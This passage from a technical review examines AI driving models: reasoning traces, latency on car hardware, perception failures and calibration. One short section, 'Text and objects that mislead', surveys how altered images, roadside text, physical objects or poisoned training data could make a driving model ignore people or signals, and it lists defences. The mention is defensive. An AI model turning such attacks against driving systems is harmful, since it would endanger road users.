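Here p̂ₖᵢ is waypoint i of trajectory k, and pᵢ is where the human driver was at that time. NVIDIA uses K = 6. The measure is reasonable when several actions would be acceptable, but one good trajectory is enough for a good score, even if the others are dangerous. If five of the six trajectories ran into the worker with the paddle and the sixth stopped where the human stopped, the score would be excellent. A car has to follow one trajectory, and in the reinforcement learning test the most likely trajectories were still about two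 metres from the human driver's path on average.

NVIDIA fine-tuned the same base model in three ways: on trajectories alone, on trajectories with a list of simple movements, and on trajectories with full reasoning. The following results, measured over six seconds, are for models with 0.5 billion parameters that also received the route.

| Model output | Nominal cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
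| Trajectory only | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Simple movements and trajectory | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| Reasoning and trajectory | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

Reasoning reduced the error by about 5% in nominal cases and almost 13% in hard ones. The gain is understandably larger where the right action depends on something unusual. But in the hard cases, about half of the gain came from listing simple movements without explaining their causes.

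The route mattered more than the reasoning in nominal cases. Giving the trajectory-only model the route cut its error by 13.7 centimetres, from 0.971 to 0.834 metres, and adding reasoning then cut it by another 4 centimetres. Without the route, reasoning reduced the error by 1.6 centimetres in the small model and by 6.8 centimetres in a model with 3 billion parameters. Larger models may benefit more from reasoning, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

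The test data came from regions that NVIDIA had kept out of training, but the data are internal, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The comparison also does not show why reasoning helped, because the reasoning model both learned from extra labels and wrote a trace before each trajectory. If the improvement came from the labels, because they taught the model what to look for, a developer could keep the benefit and leave out the trace in the car. To find out, someone would have to train a model with the reasoning labels and then run it with and without the trace.

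### Driving in simulation

For closed-loop tests, NVIDIA used its open-source simulator AlpaSim, which reconstructs a street from a recorded drive and renders what the cameras would see as the car moves away from the recorded path. NVIDIA chose 75 difficult 20-second scenarios with many interactions between road users, and gave the models no route. The AlpaSim score is the average distance in kilometres between events in which the car leaves the road or has a close encounter with another road user.

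| Measure | Trajectory only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Scenarios with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| AlpaSim score | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| AlpaSim score, at-fault close encounters only | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

The reasoning model stayed on the road more often, by more than the stated margins. The evidence that it had fewer close encounters is much weaker, because the 25% reduction NVIDIA advertises means about two scenarios instead of three, well within the margins. The at-fault score barely changed. But in NVIDIA's other test, changing the decoder roughly doubled that score, so how the model produces its trajectory may matter more for avoiding other road users than whether it reasons in words.

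The design of the test also limits what it can show. The 75 scenarios last only 25 minutes in total, and other vehicles and pedestrians replay their recorded paths whatever the car does. If the car brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the vehicle behind will not slow down, which is why the at-fault score excludes rear-end encounters. Similarly, a pedestrian will keep walking even if the car hesitates in a way that would have made a real person wait. Reasoning about how people will respond should be one of the main advantages of a model like this, but it cannot help when the traffic does not respond to the car.

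NVIDIA also left out events after the car had strayed more than four metres from the recorded path, because the rendered images become unreliable there. This exclusion may remove some of the worst driving from the results. NVIDIA says its tests on urban roads went without human intervention, but it reports neither the distance driven nor a comparison with a model that does not reason.

### Alpamayo 2 Super

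NVIDIA released a much larger successor on 4 August 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), the model combines a 32-billion-parameter VLM with a 2.3-billion-parameter action expert and still outputs 64 waypoints. It accepts images from up to seven cameras, including side and rear views. Its training data included roughly 115,000 hours of driving video and 3.7 million reasoning traces, and it was also trained with reinforcement learning.

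NVIDIA reports an AlpaSim score of 1.50 on 913 reconstructed scenes. The published scores for the family now look like this:

| Model | Scenes | AlpaSim score |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1, original experiments | 75 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| Alpamayo R1 10B, released version | 910 | 0.73 ± 0.01 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 Nano | 913 | 1.37 ± 0.10 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 913 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |

The score for the released R1 model comes from NVIDIA's *Alpamayo R1 10B*. The sets of scenes behind the first and last rows are too different to conclude that the new model drives three times as far between events. NVIDIA picked the 75 scenarios for their dense interactions, while the larger set covers a broader mix. For example, a car that has an event every 0.5 km in dense traffic and every 5 km elsewhere would score about 0.9 if half of its distance were in dense traffic. That is nearly double its score in dense traffic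 alone, with no change in its driving. The models also had different camera views, and the original test gave no route.

The last two rows can be compared more fairly because NVIDIA reports both scores for the same 913 scenes. Alpamayo 2 Super has about three times as many parameters as the previous generation, but the margins of the two scores overlap. On 1,434 difficult open-loop samples, its minADE was 0.911 metres, half a centimetre lower than Alpamayo 1.5 Nano's 0.916. Its reasoning score improved from 0.414 to 0.433, while GPT-5.5, a general model, scored 0.502 on the same benchmark. The larger model is probably somewhat better, but these results do not show a large gain in driving.

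These scores also cannot show what reasoning adds, because every model in the table reasons. None of them comes from a model running in a customer's car. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* describes the Alpamayo models as teacher models that run in data centres, from which developers can distil smaller models for vehicles.

Better closed-loop comparisons are becoming possible. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* announced a traffic model in which other road users respond to the car. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) also lets teams run their driving models in a shared closed-loop benchmark. Entering the same model with and without reasoning would provide much of the missing evidence.

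### Other comparisons, including a null result

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) made such a comparison on nuPlan, a planning benchmark built from recorded drives. The researchers trained driving models to output either a plan alone or reasoning followed by a plan, then tested them in open loop and in closed loop, again with traffic that did not react. The two versions performed almost identically across several underlying VLMs. The researchers proposed that the models learn reasoning and planning as largely separate skills.

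However, a version that received no images planned about as well as the version that could see and reason. When the researchers instead withheld the text supplied with each scene from a model trained with reinforcement learning, its performance collapsed. The models had evidently learned to plan from the text. If a model can score well on a test without seeing the road, the test can't show much of the benefit of reasoning about what is on the road. The null result is therefore good evidence that reasoning labels don't automatically improve a planner, but weaker evidence that reasoning doesn't help at a road closure.

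*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) raises another limit of the nuPlan study, which compared separately trained models and did not change the content of the reasoning within one model. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) did change it in Alpamayo 1.5 and found that the written rationale had no measurable influence on the model's trajectories. If the same is true of Alpamayo-R1, its gains probably came from training with the reasoning labels, not from writing out the reasoning while driving. This explanation fits Waymo's experience with EMMA, where it made little difference whether the model wrote its rationale before or after the trajectory.

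Reasoning may also help more in a form other than text. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents LCDrive, which proposes an action, predicts how the scene would develop if the car took it, and repeats this before deciding. It reasons in learned numerical tokens, which people cannot read. On a large driving benchmark, LCDrive produced better trajectories than both a model without reasoning and one that reasoned in text, and it was faster than either, according to its researchers. Predicting what happens if the car creeps forward is closer to the planner's task than writing a sentence about it.

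*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, still lists the connection between reasoning and action, closed-loop reliability and safety verification among the central obstacles. For now, the best evidence for written reasoning comes from NVIDIA's own results, which show clearly smaller errors on hard recorded cases and fewer departures from the road in 25 minutes of simulation. Developers have good reason to train with reasoning labels, but much less reason to assume that a car that explains its decisions will avoid more collisions.

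## Whether the answer comes in time

Every word of a reasoning trace takes time to write, and the car keeps moving in the meantime. For a VLA that reasons before it acts, the delay is roughly

total = encoding + prefill + (tokens × time per token) + action decoding

The model first encodes the camera images, then processes all of its input tokens in parallel, a step called prefill. Next, it generates the reasoning tokens one after another. Finally, it produces the trajectory in a step called action decoding.

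### Where the milliseconds go

NVIDIA timed *Alpamayo-R1* at 99 milliseconds on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a powerful workstation graphics card, with 40 reasoning tokens:

3.4 + 16.5 + (40 × 1.75) + 8.75 ≈ 99 ms

The total time falls just within the 100 ms that NVIDIA gives as the typical limit for real-time driving. Reasoning took up 70% of it, and a version without reasoning needed only 29 ms. A version that wrote its trajectory as 127 tokens instead of using a continuous decoder needed 312 ms, so the decoder saved about three times as much time as leaving out the reasoning would.

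The openly released models are much slower. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) timed the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5 at 717 ms on the same type of card, although its traces averaged only about 16 tokens. The paper then applied the speed-ups described below.

| Stage | Alpamayo-R1, timed by NVIDIA | Alpamayo 1.5, unmodified | Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 3.4 ms | 87.0 ms | 12.0 ms |
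| Prefill | 16.5 ms | 165.3 ms | 47.2 ms |
| Reasoning | 70.0 ms | 271.7 ms | 45.3 ms |
| Trajectory | 8.8 ms | 192.9 ms | 46.9 ms |
| Total | 99 ms | 717 ms | 151 ms |

Each reasoning token took about 18 ms in the unmodified model, ten times as long as in NVIDIA's test. NVIDIA's breakdown omits the model's size, so the 99 ms may well come from a much smaller model. A developer who downloads Alpamayo should not expect that speed.

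Tests on a workstation card also understate how long a model would take on a car's computer. On Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's compact computer for robots, which is similar to its Thor computer for cars, the unmodified model took 3,770 ms and the accelerated one 944 ms. Newer chips help less than their computing power suggests, because the processor has to read the model's weights from memory again for every token it generates. *Characterizing VLA Models* (2026) found that Thor, with five times the computing power of the older Orin chip, ran VLAs only 1.4 times as fast.

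### How far the car travels in the meantime

The distance covered before an answer arrives is the car's speed multiplied by the delay.

| Delay | At 50 km/h | At 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 99 ms (NVIDIA's figure for Alpamayo-R1) | 1.4 m | 3.3 m |
| 717 ms (Alpamayo 1.5, workstation card) | 10 m | 24 m |
| 944 ms (accelerated, Jetson Thor) | 13 m | 31 m |
| 3 s | 42 m | 100 m |
| 3,770 ms (unmodified, Jetson Thor) | 52 m | 126 m |

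In the earlier example, the pedestrian sets off from behind the lorry when the car is 22 metres away and travelling at 12 m/s. Braking at 7 m/s² takes about 10 metres, so the car has just under a second to start braking. With a delay of 944 ms, it would stop less than half a metre short of the pedestrian if the model began work on a new image just as the pedestrian set off. If the model had just started on the previous image, it would finish that one first, and the delay could nearly double, in which case the car would reach the pedestrian before it began to brake.

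*SWIFT* (2026) measured how delay affects a complete driving system in the Bench2Drive simulation. The researchers held back each new command for a fixed time, while the car kept its previous throttle, brake and steering settings. With a delay of 100 ms, the system had a driving score of 75.6 and succeeded on 52% of routes. The score fell to 50.2 at 500 ms and to 11.3 at one second, when the system succeeded on fewer than 1% of routes. The test is somewhat harsh, because a longer delay also meant fewer decisions, and a car following a planned trajectory could steer round a bend it had already seen while it waited. Even so, half a second is clearly too long for a model that directly controls the car in this way.

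### Slow answers and stale advice

An average delay can hide the slowest answers, which matter most. Suppose a model gives 99 answers in 70 ms each and the hundredth in 3,070 ms. The average is 100 ms, but a car moving at 50 km/h travels 43 metres while it waits for the slow answer. At ten answers a second, this would happen about every ten seconds. Slow answers may also come at bad moments, since a busy junction gives the model more to write about than an empty road.

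Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, found that Alpamayo 1 generated about ten tokens a second on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer. Its usual reasoning traces of 11 to 20 tokens therefore took one to two seconds. The researchers never saw a longer trace, but the software allows up to 256 tokens, which would take about 25 seconds. An engineer who has to guarantee a response time must plan for that maximum or lower it, though the researchers warn that lowering it may impair the model's reasoning.

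Models can run slower in a car than in the laboratory, and the car's other software can delay them further. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared five driving models in the laboratory and in a vehicle with the same type of graphics processor. Three ran more than 10% slower in the vehicle. Alpamayo 1.5 slowed from 959 to 1,337 ms and missed the study's 1,200 ms deadline in 174 of 200 runs. When the vehicle's other software was also running, its median time rose to 2,014 ms. These figures cover only the model's computation, so the full delay from camera to steering is longer.

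An answer that was correct for the image the model received can also be wrong by the time it arrives. Many of the paddles road workers use to direct traffic have "STOP" on one side and "SLOW" on the other. If a VLM reads "SLOW" and takes three seconds to recommend driving on, the worker may have already turned the paddle to "STOP". Software can label each recommendation with the time of its image and discard old ones, but then the car needs another way to decide what to do.

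### Writing less, or only when it helps

The simplest way to get a faster answer is to skip the text. *AUGUstus* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model (VLA) that produces a trajectory in under 100 ms on a data-centre processor but needs about 4.5 seconds to write a 166-token explanation. The car doesn't need the explanation to drive, because it comes after the action, so the developers switch it off when speed matters. Engineers then have no record of the model's stated reasons.

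A model that proposes several trajectories can use one trace for all of them. Alpamayo normally writes a separate trace for each, and six trajectories took 13.3 seconds on the DGX Spark. Jeon and colleagues changed it to write a single trace and made the trajectory decoder more efficient, which cut the time to 4.1 seconds. With the shared trace, the error of the best of the six trajectories rose only from 0.725 to 0.743 metres, and the simulated car drove slightly further before its first failure. Separate traces therefore seem to add little for the extra time they take.

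Other developers compress the reasoning into numerical features, which a model can produce faster than sentences. Jeon and colleagues object that any text such a model still writes does not reliably explain its trajectory and is therefore less useful for checking safety.

Reasoning only when needed keeps the text for difficult scenes. AutoVLA works this way, and AdaThinkDrive learned through reinforcement learning when to reason. *Alpamayo-R1* still wrote a trace for every input, and NVIDIA lists reasoning on demand as future work. With NVIDIA's timings, a model that reasoned in a share p of scenes would take on average

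29 + 70p ms

If the model reasoned in only one scene out of ten, the average response time would fall from 99 to 36 ms, but answers would still take 99 ms in the scenes it classifies as difficult. It must also identify those scenes before reasoning about them. If it misclassifies the worker with the paddle as an ordinary pedestrian, it may skip the reasoning and give a wrong answer.

### Doing the same work faster

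Replacing token-by-token trajectory generation is one of the less demanding ways to shorten a model's response time. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its model, LinkVLA, took 361 ms when it generated the trajectory token by token and 48 ms with a faster decoding method. With the faster method, its driving score on Bench2Drive rose slightly, from 90.66 to 91.01.

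FlashDrive speeds up every stage of Alpamayo 1.5. More efficient execution of the same computation cut the total from 717 to 513 ms, and three other changes brought it to 176 ms:

- The model normally processes four frames from each camera, three of which it has already seen. FlashDrive stores the earlier results and processes only the newest frame.
- A small draft model guesses up to eight reasoning tokens at once, and the large model checks them together. On average, it accepts between five and six.
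- The action expert recalculates the direction of its denoising only at the beginning and end, where it changes most, and reuses earlier results for four of the eight steps.

Stored results are only approximate, and using them at first raised the error of a single trajectory from 1.72 to 2.04 metres. Li and colleagues retrained the action expert to work with them, which brought the error back down to 1.73 metres. The draft model works well because driving traces are short and predictable, but for the same reason the traces may add little information.

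The last step is quantisation, which stores a model's weights as less precise numbers. FlashDrive uses four bits for each weight of the VLM and keeps the more sensitive action expert at higher precision. This reduced the total time from 176 to 151 ms.

Li and colleagues call the result nearly lossless. The error of a single trajectory fell from 1.71 to 1.57 metres, but the error of the best of six rose from 0.77 to 0.84 metres. In 100 simulated clips, the accelerated model had lower rates of collision (0.15 instead of 0.19) and of leaving the road (0.32 instead of 0.41), but it drove in the wrong lane more often. They give no margins of error for these rates, so the results show no obvious harm to driving, but no clear improvement either.

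### Smaller and quantised models on board

In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models*, Baumann, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran two language models on a Jetson Orin AGX, the onboard computer of a one-tenth-scale robotic car. The LLM reads two seconds of data about the car's position and speed and judges whether the car is following an instruction such as "Drive normally!" If not, it changes the settings of a conventional controller. The controller runs at its own fixed rate and does not wait for the LLM.

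For each model, the table compares the 16-bit version with one quantised to about five bits. Accuracy is the share of 1,600 judgements about the car's behaviour that were correct.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | Tokens per second | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion parameters | 16-bit | 82.6% | 4.7 | 15.3 s |
| | Quantised | 85.0% | 32.5 | 4.8 s |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 16-bit | 87.3% | 2.1 | 30.5 s |
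| | Quantised | 87.0% | 22.1 | 5.5 s |

Quantisation barely reduced accuracy on this task. The quantised models ran faster, but they also ran on different software, llama.cpp. Five-bit weights take up about a third of the space of 16-bit ones, so the change of software probably explains much of Qwen's tenfold gain in tokens per second. The quantised model was a little worse at adjusting the controller. In simulation, its changes improved the car's adherence to instructions by 47% on average, compared with 52% for the 16-bit version.

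An answer after 5.5 seconds is fast enough for a passenger who asks for a smoother ride, but too slow for an emergency. Even this small car would travel about 28 to 39 metres in that time at its normal speed of 5 to 7 m/s.

Developers can also distil a large model into a smaller one. *RT-VLA* (2026) describes a case where its distilled model began to steer around an obstacle within 1.5 seconds, while the larger SimLingo took 27.5 seconds to reach a similar stage and missed its chance to merge. This is a single selected example, and the LinkVLA study timed SimLingo at only 34 ms per step. Such comparisons depend on the hardware and the test set-up.

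### A slow model beside a fast planner

Yang and colleagues used a fast controller to drive the car, so updating their VLM's labels every two seconds was acceptable, because road surface and visibility usually change slowly. But a car at 120 km/h travels 67 metres between updates, so it could be on snow while its controller is still set for a dry road.

*Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) describes a VLA whose reasoning part updates five times a second and whose action part updates twenty times a second. During training, the age of the context given to the action part varies randomly, so the action part learns to act on slightly outdated context. This makes delay less harmful, but the action part still cannot use a fact that the reasoning part has not yet inferred.

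The VLM's general knowledge therefore helps mainly when a situation develops slowly enough for the VLM to interpret it. If a car travelling at 50 km/h detects a road closure 100 metres ahead, the VLM has about seven seconds to interpret it. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a lorry, the fast planner has to respond alone.

### Why not call a model in the cloud?

A data centre can run larger models than a car can, but their answers have to reach the car over a mobile network. Baumann and colleagues object to relying on cloud models because of delay, unstable connections, and security and privacy concerns.

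Delay may be the easiest of these problems to reduce. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026) modelled driving over 5G and future 6G networks with two time limits, 100 ms for quick reactions and 300 ms for deliberate decisions. On 2025 hardware, generating a VLA's output took about 114 ms, which exceeds the shorter limit even before any network delay. Storing the weights in eight bits would roughly halve this time. With the longer limit, cloud driving by a VLA was feasible in 293 of 432 modelled combinations of conditions as early as 2026. These results come from calculations, not road tests. Occasional long waits for a network slot remain a problem under the shorter limit.

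General-purpose models are far slower in practice. *DrivingBench* (2026) had several of them drive a real Toyota Corolla, which could keep moving while it waited for their next command. The median wait for a new motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's Astra to 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Fable. At 50 km/h, a car would cover 68 metres in 4.9 seconds. Stopping to wait for a command added another delay, because the Corolla's steering moved only once the car was rolling. From a standstill, the wheels took a median of 4.0 seconds to complete most of a steering change, compared with 1.9 seconds on the move.

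Even a faster model in the cloud would be unreachable when the car loses its connection. A car that enters a tunnel without a signal must keep driving or stop safely, so it needs an onboard driving system that can do both without the cloud.

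## Errors of perception and judgement

A driving model that answers in time can still be wrong. At the road closure, a VLM might overlook the worker or misjudge the distance. It might see the worker but read "STOP" as "SLOW", or read the paddle correctly but decide that a green light further on takes priority. It might also get all of this right, then give a different answer when an engineer rewords the prompt. Any of these errors could send the car into the closed road, but each needs a different remedy. *Drive-P2D* (2026), which presents a benchmark covering both perception and decisions, criticises many other driving tests for separating the two or making failures hard to diagnose.

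### DriveBench and the black images

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) examined whether models' answers about driving depend on the camera images at all. Their benchmark, DriveBench, contains 1,261 questions about 200 moments from recorded drives. The questions cover how a road user is moving, where it will go, what the ego vehicle should do, and how it will steer and change speed.

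Software then degraded the images in 15 ways. It changed the brightness, added fog, rain or snow, and imitated water or dirt on the lens. It also simulated blur, damaged data and failed cameras. In the most extreme test, every image was black, so the models had only the text of the question.

Xie and colleagues tested 12 VLMs and had GPT-3.5 grade the answers from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, the only commercial model in the test, received these grades:

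| Questions | Normal images | Degraded images | Black images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 35.4 | 35.3 | 36.5 |
| Prediction | 51.3 | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Planning | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Behaviour of the ego vehicle | 45.4 | 44.3 | 50.0 |

GPT-4o did about as well without images as with them, whereas people's grade for behaviour questions fell from 69.5 with normal images to 54.1 with degraded ones. The pattern was the same for multiple-choice accuracy, which ignores the quality of the explanation. On perception questions, GPT-4o chose correctly 59.0% of the time with images and 59.5% without them, while people reached 93.3% with normal images.

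The models could answer because the questions contained clues. Many questions stated which camera showed an object and where it appeared in the image, and an object near the middle of the front view is probably a vehicle going straight ahead. In the dataset from which DriveBench takes its questions, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the behaviour questions. Xie and colleagues balanced the answers but kept the positions in the questions. The planning grades have another explanation. Advice such as "keep a safe distance" suits almost any street, so a grader will tend to accept it.

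A flaw in the test therefore explains part of the result. The result is still worrying, because a model that relies on typical patterns instead of the images will seem competent until the street is unusual. But some models clearly did use the images. The accuracy of the largest Qwen2-VL model on perception questions fell from 60.0% to 23.5% when the images were removed.

The models could often recognise a poor-quality image, but they seldom mentioned the problem unprompted. When they were told about the problem in the question, some replied that they could not tell what was happening, and GPT-4o's accuracy on dark images dropped by 13 percentage points. In a car, software would first have to detect that the image was dark and include that in the prompt.

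### What newer models still get wrong

The models tested in DriveBench are now outdated. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, most of them much newer and all small enough to consider running in a car. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with clean images in every column except glare.

| Model | Objects and counts | The same, with glare | Distance and heading | Driving theory |
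|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 | 29.5 | 18.1 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 38.0 | 29.8 | 13.1 | 55.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 | 37.2 | 11.7 | 53.8 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 50.0 | 45.1 | 9.5 | 45.5 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 | 36.4 | 8.9 | 50.4 |

The object questions are about whether something is present, how many there are, what it is and what it is doing. No model answered more than half of them correctly. A low sun could lower accuracy further, since glare reduced Qwen3.5's accuracy by nearly 13 percentage points. A car that misses a worker in the glare may not stop. The drop also shows that most of these models were using the image.

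A model may also report a pedestrian who isn't there, and the car may then brake hard in front of the traffic behind it. When DriveBench simulated water on the lens, most models listed pedestrians and traffic signals that were not visible. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) tested six small open models from 2024 and 2025 for a related fault. They asked yes-or-no questions about where road users were, what they would do and how the car should respond. When the right answer was "no", Moondream 2B answered "yes" 86% of the time.

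The distance questions count an answer as correct if the distance is within 25% and the heading within 10 degrees. For the pedestrian 22 metres away in the earlier example, any distance estimate from 16.5 to 27.5 metres would be accepted. The car needed about 16 metres to stop, so even an accepted overestimate could use up nearly all of its margin. The best model still passed less than a fifth of the time. Alpamayo's low score should be interpreted cautiously because its action expert computes the trajectory without first stating distances in words. Low scores are more serious for systems that rely on a VLM's written estimate.

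Models also confuse directions. In one DriveBench example, GPT-4o inferred that a pedestrian was turning left because the pedestrian was moving towards the left of the image. *Are VLMs Ready for Lane Topology Awareness in Autonomous Driving?* (2025) tests how well models understand the connections between lanes and their left-right order, and it calls spatial reasoning a fundamental bottleneck. At a road closure, a model with this weakness might direct the car into the closed lane.

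Models can miss small signals. GPT-4o judged that a car with its indicator on was going straight ahead, which could lead the ego vehicle to pull out in front of it. The six models scored between 78% and 87% on Gangisetty and colleagues' perception questions about junctions, which cover traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians.

A model can also identify everything in a scene correctly and apply the wrong rule, for example by following the green light instead of the worker directing traffic. The driving theory questions in the table come from French driving tests and offer two to four options, so guessing would score between 25% and 50%. Scores of 46% to 56% are poor for a system meant to follow the rules of the road. However, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model misread the picture or applied the wrong rule. *Fine Grained Evaluation of Large Vision Language Models in Autonomous Driving*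 (2025) makes these errors easier to tell apart by putting traffic knowledge in its own category.

Gangisetty and colleagues found that some models were much better at perception than at judgement. At junctions, Qwen2.5-VL answered 87% of perception questions correctly but only 57% of questions about hazards. InternVL3 scored 87% and 81%, so the gap is not inevitable. Software derived the correct answers from the dataset's labels, and a human driver might disagree with some of the answers about hazards.

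Larger models do not necessarily handle poor images better. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a test not specific to driving, strongly warping the image lowered the score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL by 7.4 percentage points and that of the 30-billion-parameter version by 13.9. The best of the more than 25 models in *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* were competitive with people on basic perception, although the study also reports an 18.2% gap between VLMs and people. People also did poorly on that test, so matching their performance would not be enough to trust a model to drive.

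### The same situation, a different answer

A reliable model should change its answer when the scene changes in a way that matters, but not when only the wording of the question changes. Gangisetty and colleagues tested models for both. When questions were reworded, the models' answers stayed consistent 79% to 87% of the time on bad weather, but only 55% to 61% of the time on road users' positions and movements.

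The models had more trouble with negation. When a weather question asked whether the driver should *not* do something, five of the six models scored between 37% and 52%, and Qwen2.5-VL scored 73%. Guessing would give 50%. An engineer who changes "Is it safe to enter the junction?" to "Is it unsafe to enter the junction?" could get a "yes" to both, and a car acting on the wrong answer could drive into crossing traffic.

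The researchers also used image-processing software to add fog, rain or snow to clear images. The models changed their answers in 13% to 39% of cases. There is no ideal rate, because fog should change the answer to whether headlights are needed but not to whether a road has two lanes. Still, Moondream's 13% is consistent with its tendency to answer "yes" whatever the image contains.

The choice of model can change the style of driving as well as its accuracy. In *Probing Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Bao, Zhao and Li (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 text descriptions of four situations: merging onto a motorway, letting another vehicle merge, following a cyclist and approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. They used 1,500 variants of each situation, with different weather, speeds, road users and passenger urgency, and divided them among the models and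 among prompts in English, Chinese and French. Each model had to pick one of three actions. When merging, for example, it could force its way in, signal and see whether others made room, or wait.

A statistical model then estimated each factor's effect with the others held constant. Bao and colleagues report effects per standard deviation and note that an actual switch, such as from one model to another, has about twice that effect. On that basis, GPT-4o was roughly 55 percentage points more likely to wait than the other two LLMs. A forced merge was about 11 points more likely with Chinese prompts than with English ones, and about 14 points more likely with French prompts.

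The pattern held only partly in other situations. Llama merged more assertively than GPT-4o but always stayed behind the cyclist. At the crossing, nearly every answer was to slow down and creep forward while watching the pedestrian. When another vehicle was merging, English prompts again led to more cautious choices than French ones, but the paper's table and text contradict each other on the effect of Chinese prompts.

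These were single choices from written descriptions, with no simulated or real driving. The most cautious choice also isn't always the safest, since a car that waits at the end of a slip road may have to join fast traffic from a standstill. Still, a company that replaces its LLM or translates its prompts for a new market should retest the driving, even if the new version scores just as well on general benchmarks.

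### Why average accuracy hides failures

Two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. On Gangisetty and colleagues' weather questions, PaliGemma and SmolVLM both scored 66.7%:

| Model | Correct when the answer was "yes" | Correct when the answer was "no" |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 3B | 67.8% | 65.8% |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 43.8% | 85.8% |

SmolVLM missed more than half of the cases in which the right answer was "yes". If the question is whether the car should slow down for fog, these are the dangerous errors, and the average score does not show them. The scores also exclude replies that software could not read as "yes" or "no", although a car would still have to do something after such a reply.

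Rare situations have even less influence on an average. The weather test contains 108 photographs, only 16 of them foggy. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than 1% of foggy scenes, a test would need about 300 independent foggy scenes without a failure, by the same arithmetic as for miles without a fatality. More questions about the same 16 photographs would not substitute for additional scenes. Developers who care about fog, or about people directing traffic, have to collect enough of those cases and report their results separately.

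### When a model is sure and wrong

A model could make up for some of its errors by signalling when it is unsure, so that the car could slow down. This requires calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers given with 90% confidence, about 90 should be correct.

The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

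ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 42 (70%) right. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 percentage points, all from the answers it gave with 90% confidence.

Mammen and colleagues measured far larger calibration errors. On the object questions, Gemma 4's error was 54.7 points with clean images and 63.3 with glare. If the model was overconfident throughout, adding these figures to its accuracy gives an average confidence of about 93% in both cases, so glare would have reduced its accuracy without reducing its confidence. Programming a car to slow down whenever confidence fell below 80% would then have helped very little.

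Even a well-calibrated model may give no indication of which answers to reject. For example, a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Mammen and colleagues therefore also tested whether an uncertainty score, based partly on how much the image contributed to the answer, could separate right answers from wrong ones. On this test, the five models scored between 49% and 57% for the driving theory questions, where chance would give 50%. DriveFusionQA scored 49%, although it had the lowest calibration error of the five on those questions.

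### Text and objects that mislead

People can also cause errors deliberately. A VLM reads text in an image as well as recognising objects, so words or patterns placed beside a road may influence its output. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys such threats to VLAs, including altered images, physical objects, misleading instructions and corrupted training data. These attacks could make a car ignore a person or signal that it would normally respond to.

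DriveBench gives some idea of how strongly a few words can affect a model's answer, though it includes no attacks. Mentioning the snow in questions about snowy images lowered LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy by 32 percentage points. This figure doesn't predict how well an attack would work, because some of the drop was reasonable caution about a poor image and the words were in the question, not on a sign.

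Developers can defend a model during training by vetting the data and exposing it to more varied inputs. In the car, they can limit which decisions the model may make, monitor its behaviour and provide a physical fail-safe. A second kind of sensor can also help, because a printed picture of a person may fool a camera while lidar measures a flat surface. Defences that run in the car add delay. The survey lists guaranteed protection for whole trajectories as an open problem.

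### What training, retrieval and other sensors improve

Specific remedies can reduce some of these errors, so the results don't show that VLMs are useless for driving. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) tested models on recordings from real fog, rain and snow, with lidar and radar data drawn as overhead maps. Existing models often chose a cautious action but could not reliably tell where the danger was or which trajectories were safe. The researchers then trained their own model on normal weather and improved it with reinforcement learning on bad weather. It became better at recognising what each sensor could not see, locating objects and choosing safe actions. However, the training and test questions follow the same templates, so some of the improvement may come from learning the style of the test.

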